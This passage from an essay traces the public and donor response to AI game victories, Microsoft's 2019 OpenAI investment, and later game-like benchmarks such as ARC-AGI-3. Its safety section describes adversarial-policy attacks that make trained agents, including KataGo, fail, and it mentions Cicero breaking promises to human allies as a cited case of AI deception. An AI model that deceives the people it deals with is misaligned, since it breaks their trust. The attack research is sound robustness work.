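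Some of the worry may have led to safety work inside OpenAI that left no public record. The company had about 100 employees in March 2019, researching capabilities, safety and policy, but it did not publish how many worked in each area.

### Why Microsoft invested $1bn in 2019

Microsoft announced a $1bn investment in OpenAI in July 2019, three months after OpenAI Five beat OG. The Dota win may have persuaded Microsoft, but the dates alone don't establish that.

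In a 12 June email in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been wrong to be highly dismissive of AI laboratories while they were competing over the most impressive "game-playing stunt". He wrote that he began to take them more seriously when they used their existing infrastructure to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

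His example was BERT, a Google language model. Even with a template to work from, Microsoft took about six months to train the large version, which had 340 million parameters, because its infrastructure was not good enough. In that time Google had put BERT into its products and moved on to larger models. Google had also just gained ten percentage points on one of the measures Microsoft used to compare how well search engines answered questions. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal.

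Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, takes Scott's regret to be about DeepMind's work on Go. Most of the email is blacked out, however, and Scott names no game or particular OpenAI system in the readable parts. He was writing about OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain together, so he could equally have had Dota or StarCraft in mind. He regretted missing the ambition behind the games, because that ambition had led the laboratories to improve everything from data centres to programming tools. He did not say that the games themselves had turned out to be important.

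Other evidence also suggests that Microsoft invested because of language models. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that he and Scott decided to invest because OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models looked more promising than other approaches. Gates opposed the deal and wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. In a memo asking the board for the $1bn, Scott and Hood warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead, according to GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony. They argued that Azure needed a customer with extremely demanding AI work so Microsoft could learn what it had to build.

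OpenAI was moving in the same direction. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that after one last Dota tournament, the company would regard "model-free" RL, the kind it used to train OpenAI Five, as complete. He also reported fast progress on language.

Dota still contributed to the deal indirectly. In 2017 it helped convince OpenAI's leaders that they needed far more money than donors would give, so in March 2019 they set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could make a limited return. Without a change like this, Microsoft could have given OpenAI cheap computing but could not have bought a share of its profits. Hood was unimpressed by the cap, which she noted was higher than the value of 90% of public companies.

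In return for its $1bn, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to its technology. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The investment was about 25 times annual AI safety funding at the time, which 80,000 Hours estimated at $40m. Nadella spoke of keeping safety at the centre of the partnership, and OpenAI may have spent some of the money on safety research, but the published documents do not mention any money set aside for it.

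### What reached safety research

OpenAI and DeepMind both suggested that their work on games would help make AI safer. DeepMind hoped league training would help because StarCraft professionals used to beat programs by provoking them into mistakes, and the league made that harder.

OpenAI had met the same problem with its one-on-one program. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that the program could beat a strong test player but that people could exploit it "by playing weirdly". Eight days later he reported that they no longer could, but this proved wrong when more people played it. He was just as optimistic about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network, such as a photo of a panda that a program mistakes for a gibbon. He predicted that OpenAI would completely solve that problem by the end of August 2017, but researchers were still working on it years later.

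Safety researchers outside the laboratories then studied how to beat such programs on purpose. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Stuart Russell, attacked simulated robots that OpenAI researchers had trained by self-play to wrestle, block and kick. The attack works in three steps:

1. Take a trained agent, the "victim", and stop it from learning any further.
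2. Train a new agent against it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning.
3. Check whether the new agent wins by playing well or by making the victim play badly.

The attackers needed less than 3% as much training as their victims. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The attacking blocker learned to fall over and lie in a strange position without touching the runner, and the runner often fell over too. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, so what it saw must have been confusing it. Further training protected the runner against that attacker, but the researchers could train a new attacker that beat it.

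These attackers are very similar to AlphaStar's main exploiters, but Gleave and colleagues used them to find out how unreliable a finished agent was, not to make it stronger.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that this kind of attack works on highly skilled programs as well as on simulated robots. Its target was KataGo, a free Go program that learned by self-play and is much stronger than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it at ordinary Go. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur on the research team learned the method and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

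The next study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024), tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions with such rings to its training. The second used a different type of neural network, and the third alternated for several rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. Each defence helped against the attackers it was designed for, but newly trained attackers still won more than three-quarters of their games.

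The alternating defence is similar to league training, so its failure is evidence against DeepMind's hope that such methods would make AI systems reliable. The evidence isn't conclusive, because AlphaStar's league had hundreds of opponents with more varied strategies. Outside researchers couldn't run the same test on AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, because neither laboratory released its finished program. KataGo was free to download, so the best-known safety research on superhuman game programs was about Go.

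## Why did victories in games stop being news?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar got less attention than AlphaGo, but the size of the drop varied by audience. It was modest among people who watched online in English, and there was no drop for one Dota match. The largest recorded difference was in East Asia.

### How many people watched

Live viewing figures exist for all three programs, but nobody measured the three audiences in the same way. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* gives the audience on DeepMind's YouTube channel for AlphaGo's first two games. OpenAI published a figure for the August 2018 match in which OpenAI Five beat a team of commentators and former professionals. *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* (Stokel-Walker, 2019) gives a higher figure than the technology site 9to5Google for the January 2019 broadcast in which DeepMind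 revealed AlphaStar.

| Event | Viewers | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo v Lee, game 1, 9 March 2016 | 99,896 | Peak on DeepMind's YouTube channel | British Go Association |
| AlphaGo v Lee, game 2, 10 March 2016 | Over 80,000 | Online viewers | British Go Association |
| OpenAI Five, 5 August 2018 | 100,000 | People watching the livestream at once | OpenAI |
| AlphaStar, 24 January 2019 | Over 55,000 | Livestream viewers | Stokel-Walker |
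| AlphaStar, 24 January 2019 | About 34,000 | Live viewers on YouTube and Twitch | 9to5Google |

OpenAI Five's match had about as many simultaneous viewers as AlphaGo's first game. AlphaStar had between a third and a little over half as many, depending on which figure is right. OpenAI gave no audience figure when it announced the more important win over OG.

The gap is somewhat bigger for recordings. Let's Play Index's *Match 1*, a page of YouTube statistics, lists 3,074,178 views for AlphaGo's first game. DeepMind's five StarCraft II videos had 3,666,070 views in total, an average of about 730,000 each. However, neither count has a date, and the AlphaGo recording had been online for almost three years when DeepMind revealed AlphaStar.

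The numbers from East Asia are far larger. Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched live streams of the Lee match, and that a hashtag about it got 200 million pageviews on the social network Sina Weibo. The South Korean channel KBS suspended its normal programmes to show the last game. Hassabis's worldwide figure of more than 200 million viewers is about 2,000 times the YouTube peak, so almost everyone who saw the match must have seen it some other way.

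These large figures come from the company that owned AlphaGo, and one person can account for many pageviews. No comparable figures exist for the later programs' audiences in China or South Korea, although OpenAI Five played a Chinese team and StarCraft has long been popular in South Korea. The real gap may therefore be smaller than it looks.

Even Dota fans seem to have preferred watching people. According to Player.One's *The International 2019 Was Twitch's Most Watched Dota 2 Event Ever*, the statistics site GitHyp counted about 1.1 million Twitch viewers for the 2019 final, played by two human teams. That is eleven times OpenAI's figure for August 2018, though GitHyp may have counted everyone who tuned in at any point rather than the number watching at once.

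### Searches and newspapers

Search data also suggest strong interest in AI in East Asia. In AI Futures' *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?*, Jebari, Vartanova and Strimling used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search is relative to others. Searches about AI spiked in March 2016 in countries where many people searched for AlphaGo, but not in other countries. Four of the five countries with the highest recent interest in AI were in East Asia. The study leaves out China, where few people use Google, and does not test for a similar spike after AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

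The emphasis on East Asia suggests that the United States and Britain were among the countries that had no spike. If so, AlphaGo did little to raise general interest in AI where most AI safety donors lived, and the later programs had a smaller effect to match there than AlphaGo's reputation implies.

Press coverage is the hardest to compare. The British Go Association's list of British reports on the Lee match includes the BBC, Sky News, the Daily Mail and the Financial Times. Journalists also asked AI researchers about everything from self-driving cars to the future of the human race, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. New Scientist, Scientific American and Smithsonian Magazine covered AlphaStar, but they cover science regularly. Without a count of articles for each result, it is impossible to say how much coverage shrank.

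AlphaGo also played Lee Sedol at a good time to attract press coverage, since news interest in AI had been growing for about six years. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) examined 30 years of news articles and found that the share mentioning AI was lowest in 1995 and began to rise dramatically in late 2009. The data stop in 2016, so they cannot show whether later game results affected coverage.

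### Did people see the later wins coming?

People who expect a result have less reason to react to it. In an early 2019 survey, Korzekwa asked whether people had expected a StarCraft program as good as AlphaStar by then. Of the 20 respondents, eight had expected it at about that time, seven later and one earlier, while four had no expectation. When Korzekwa gave more weight to people who knew more about the subject, AlphaStar came an average of nine months earlier than expected. By contrast, Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* described AlphaGo's win as coming a decade earlier than many had predicted.

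The survey is weak evidence. Five respondents had some affiliation with AI Impacts, which studies AI progress, so they were hardly typical. Respondents also answered after the matches, when it is easy for people to believe they had expected the result. Korzekwa thought the forecasting questions were too loosely worded to support many conclusions.

Some specialists were more surprised. Niels Justesen, of the IT University of Copenhagen, told Stokel-Walker that AlphaStar was unexpected because earlier attempts to learn the whole game had been far below human level. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that play this strong had seemed perhaps a couple of years away, which is still a much smaller surprise than a decade.

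DeepMind had also given plenty of warning. It announced its StarCraft project with the game's maker, Blizzard, in November 2016 and released tools for other researchers in August 2017. Oriol Vinyals, who led the work, gave public updates in March and November 2018. Korzekwa suspects that some respondents had expected a long wait until they heard in 2016 that DeepMind was working on the game. But the warnings were imprecise. In the November update, less than six weeks before AlphaStar beat TLO, Vinyals said it was still a bit early for the program to play against the audience.

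### How a harder game can carry less news

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, explains why expectations matter so much. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a donor gives a 30% chance to "fast progress", meaning that AI will match people at most work within a few decades, and a 70% chance to slow progress. The odds of fast progress are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. When a new result arrives, the donor multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the result was under fast progress than under slow progress:

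- If the result was five times likelier, the odds become 0.43 × 5 = 2.14. The probability of fast progress rises to 2.14 / 3.14, or 68%.
- If it was only 1.5 times likelier, the odds become 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64, and the probability rises to 0.64 / 1.64, or 39%.

This calculation doesn't depend on how hard the game is. Before AlphaGo, the donor might have given a program a 50% chance of beating a Go champion by 2016 if progress was fast and 10% if it was slow, a ratio of five. Once a rich laboratory had won at Go and was openly working on StarCraft, a win over professionals by 2019 might have seemed 90% likely if progress was fast and 60% likely if it was slow, a ratio of 1.5. Although StarCraft is the harder game, by then a win was likely whether progress was fast or slow.

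A donor who was 68% confident in fast progress after AlphaGo would have given AlphaStar about an 80% chance of winning, so its success would raise that confidence only to 76%. A failure would have cut it to 35%, because failure had a 10% chance under fast progress and a 40% chance under slow progress.

The later games should have mattered more to people who started from different assumptions. Someone who dismissed AlphaGo because Go has no hidden information should have treated AlphaStar's wins at StarCraft as much stronger evidence. Even people who expected OpenAI Five to win could have been surprised that its training didn't require new algorithms, since OpenAI itself had thought it would. Its defeats in August 2018 were evidence in the other direction, at least until it won the next spring.

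### One win after another

The StarCraft and Dota results were part of a long run of similar announcements. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player poker. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie that May, and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program beat Dendi in August. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October and AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, in December. In July 2018 it presented agents that played Capture the Flag, a team contest in a shooting game. A year later Facebook and Carnegie Mellon announced Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker. With AlphaStar's two announcements and the OG match, that makes ten successes in under three years.

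DeepMind encouraged people to see AlphaStar as part of a series. Its January 2019 article on AlphaStar begins with the decades researchers had spent testing AI on games, and introduces StarCraft as the latest "grand challenge". Smithsonian Magazine also placed AlphaStar at the end of a sequence that ran from backgammon through chess to Go.

AlphaGo had predecessors too, so being part of a series cannot be enough to make a result dull. One difference is that many people saw Go as the end of the series. *Learning to Play* calls it a hold-out of the supremacy of human intelligence, and Google called it the most complex board game people had devised. After so much coverage of a victory in what was seen as the last game, it was probably harder to interest an editor in a victory in another one.

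After six of the ten successes, OpenAI's stream in August 2018 still reached 100,000 viewers, though audiences should have shrunk steadily if people had simply grown tired of these wins. Most of those viewers were presumably Dota fans with their own reasons to watch, so repetition may still have put off general newspapers. The effect of repetition is also hard to separate from that of expectation, because each win made the next one less surprising.

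### Go had Lee Sedol

Go's place in East Asian culture best explains the audience figures. The game reached Korea in the fifth century and its best players are celebrities there, according to The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark*, which calls Lee the Roger Federer of Go. Jebari and colleagues add that early Chinese literature lists Go among the essential skills of a gentleman. AlphaStar's first two opponents ranked 44th and 13th in the world, according to Stokel-Walker. OG were world champions, but few people outside Dota had heard of the five-player team.

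The Lee match was also more exciting to follow. It lasted a week and had a $1m prize, and nobody knew the result in advance, so journalists had a new story after each game. After winning the fourth game, Lee said he had never received so many congratulations for a single win. DeepMind showed AlphaStar's ten wins more than a month after they were played, and AlphaStar lost its only live game. The October version played anonymously, so there was no public match to watch.

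A famous opponent did not guarantee a large audience. In 2017, when AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, Chinese censors banned live coverage, The Irish Times reported. The ban cut off much of the audience, although several Chinese streaming sites got round it by copying the moves onto their own boards.

The opponents' celebrity explains much less about what safety donors did. People who followed AI closely enough to fund research on its dangers would have heard about AlphaStar whoever it played, and some were arguing about it within weeks. Lee's fame could affect them only indirectly, by getting their friends, employers or governments to talk about AI.

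### GPT-2 gave people something else to discuss

On 14 February 2019, three weeks after AlphaStar's broadcast, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. It held back the full version because people might use it to produce misleading news, spam or abuse. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI Five beat OG and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster while researchers were debating whether OpenAI had been right to withhold the full model.

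GPT-2's danger was easy to explain because a program that writes convincing text can write convincing lies, and anyone with a copy can use it. To see a similar danger in AlphaStar, people had to imagine a different system that did not exist yet. Fortune (2019) remarked that a game like StarCraft would seem to have obvious military applications, but AlphaStar could only play StarCraft, and DeepMind did not release it.

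OpenAI also presented GPT-2 and OpenAI Five very differently. It discussed possible misuse when it announced GPT-2. Two months later, in its article on the OG match, it emphasised that OpenAI Five could play on a team with people, and wrote that this made it hopeful about how beneficial future AI could be. It left others to raise the dangers of the Dota program.

GPT-2 came after the 2018 Dota results, so it cannot explain the weak response to them. It also raised a different worry, that people would misuse a tool rather than lose control of a machine. It probably gave people already working on AI policy a more urgent subject in 2019, but there is no evidence that it drew money away from anything a game result would otherwise have inspired.

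### What laboratories did after 2019

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor two days after the OG match. It planned to keep using Dota 2 to study how programs could learn from less data and work with people. Players seem to have liked the idea of working with the program. In the Arena that week, 18,689 people played alongside OpenAI Five and 15,019 played against it, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. But Dota soon stopped being one of OpenAI's main projects.

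DeepMind's best-known work also moved away from games. In 2020 its program AlphaFold won a protein structure prediction contest by a wide margin, and in 2021 the company announced a large language model called Gopher.

Two impressive game results appeared in late 2022, a bad time for publicity because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. On 22 November Meta announced Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero negotiated with people in writing and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. On 1 December the journal *Science* published DeepMind's paper on DeepNash, which reached the top three on a website for Stratego, a war game in which players cannot see the ranks of enemy pieces.

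A Stratego program had little chance of competing with ChatGPT for attention. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a clear increase in articles about AI from the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The average article also mentioned AI 11.8 times, up from 8.8. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Stewart (2023) used Google search data and found ChatGPT more popular than Taylor Swift.

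Cicero had some influence on safety research, because researchers later cited its broken promises to human allies as an example of AI deception. These citations are not evidence that Cicero brought new money into the field.

### Games as tests of general models

Since 2025, developers have mostly used games to test general models rather than systems built for a particular game. Claude and Gemini played Pokémon on public livestreams that year. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, opened its Game Arena with a chess tournament between language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. An ordinary chess program, which can only play chess, would have beaten any of them easily.

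ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a harder test of this kind. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, describes it as a set of new environments that resemble video games. Players get no instructions and must find out by experiment what their actions do and what counts as winning. Their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, had criticised game results for rewarding practice, and a model cannot practise a game that its developers have never seen.

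At first the new test looked very difficult for AI systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best of them scored below 1%, while people could solve every environment. ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%, and traced their failures to three recurring errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

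Much of the difficulty came from the "harness", the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled the company, because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved an old problem in mathematics. OpenAI tripled the score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

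The next models did far better. The table shows their scores with two setups. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes, while a "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The September scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Results published | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
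|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| 4 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Constantin (2026) argued in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the model should not get credit for the September result. Like the dispute over AlphaStar's view of the map, this objection concerns how much a program was helped by the way engineers connected it to a game. The objection is reasonable for the last 37 percentage points, but even with the standard harness, the best score had risen from below 1% to 62.7% in under six months. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so, unlike OpenAI Five, it was not winning through huge amounts of practice.

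There is no sign that any of these results changed what safety donors or researchers work on. ARC Prize responded by starting to build a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to show whether models can come up with new ideas. It hopes to launch the test in early 2027. Faisal reports that the foundation also compared the skills needed for ARC-AGI-3 with those behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Winning at a board game was among the most impressive things an AI system had done in 2016, but by December 2026 a perfect score on a set of unfamiliar games competed for attention with the solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics.
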